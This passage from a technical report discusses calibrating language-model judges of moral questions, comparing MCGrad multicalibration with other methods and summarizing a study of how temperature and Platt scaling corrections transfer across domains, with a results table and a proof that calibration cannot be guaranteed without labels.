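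MCGrad's advantage on those datasets also depended on how the groups were chosen. Over a very large collection of automatically generated groups, MCGrad cut the error by 56% on average, while the best competing method cut it by 12%. On short lists of groups that researchers specified in advance, the figures were 54% and 51%, and MCGrad was best on only 5 of the 11 datasets. For a moral judge with a dozen named rater groups, the choice of algorithm may therefore matter less than whether the data include the raters' traits.

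### Moving a correction to new cases

A correction learned from one kind of case may make a judge's probabilities worse on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this in September with 13 language models that stated the probability that an answer was correct. They fitted a correction on one of eight domains, such as arithmetic or summarization, and applied it to another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. Each correction was a single curve, so the study did not test multicalibration, and its labels recorded whether answers were correct rather than human verdicts.

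The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment. A transfer counts as harmful if the correction raised the squared error on the new domain.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in squared error | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | Another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
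| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

The contrast between 34% and 9% that Afrin and Shihab emphasize reflects changes in both the method and the source of the labels. For temperature scaling alone, using labels from the new domain lowered the rate of harm only from 13% to 9%, well within the margin of error. Platt scaling transferred much worse, probably because its second number shifts all the probabilities up or down, and the right shift depends on how hard the domain is. This suggests that multicalibration would also transfer poorly, since it can learn a separate shift for every region.

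Transferring a correction between domains may also work less well for better judges. Four stronger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, started with more accurate probabilities, and Platt scaling fitted on another domain made those probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the squared error by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount. Each domain had just 40 questions, so these results are reliable only as averages.

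Without labels from the new domain, no method can guarantee calibration. The proof compares two worlds that differ only in their labels. For example, suppose every new case is the same act, which 25% of people condemn in one world and 75% condemn in the other. Any method without labels must state the same probability in both worlds, so it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. The argument also applies to a new group of raters, because we can't tell from the old group's verdicts how the new group will judge.

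Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two domains could predict which transfers would do harm. The correlation was 0.25, with an error range that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They conclude that a developer with a few labels from the new domain should use them to fit a correction. Sixteen labels can be enough to fit one number, but far too few to show that the corrected judge is calibrated within each group.
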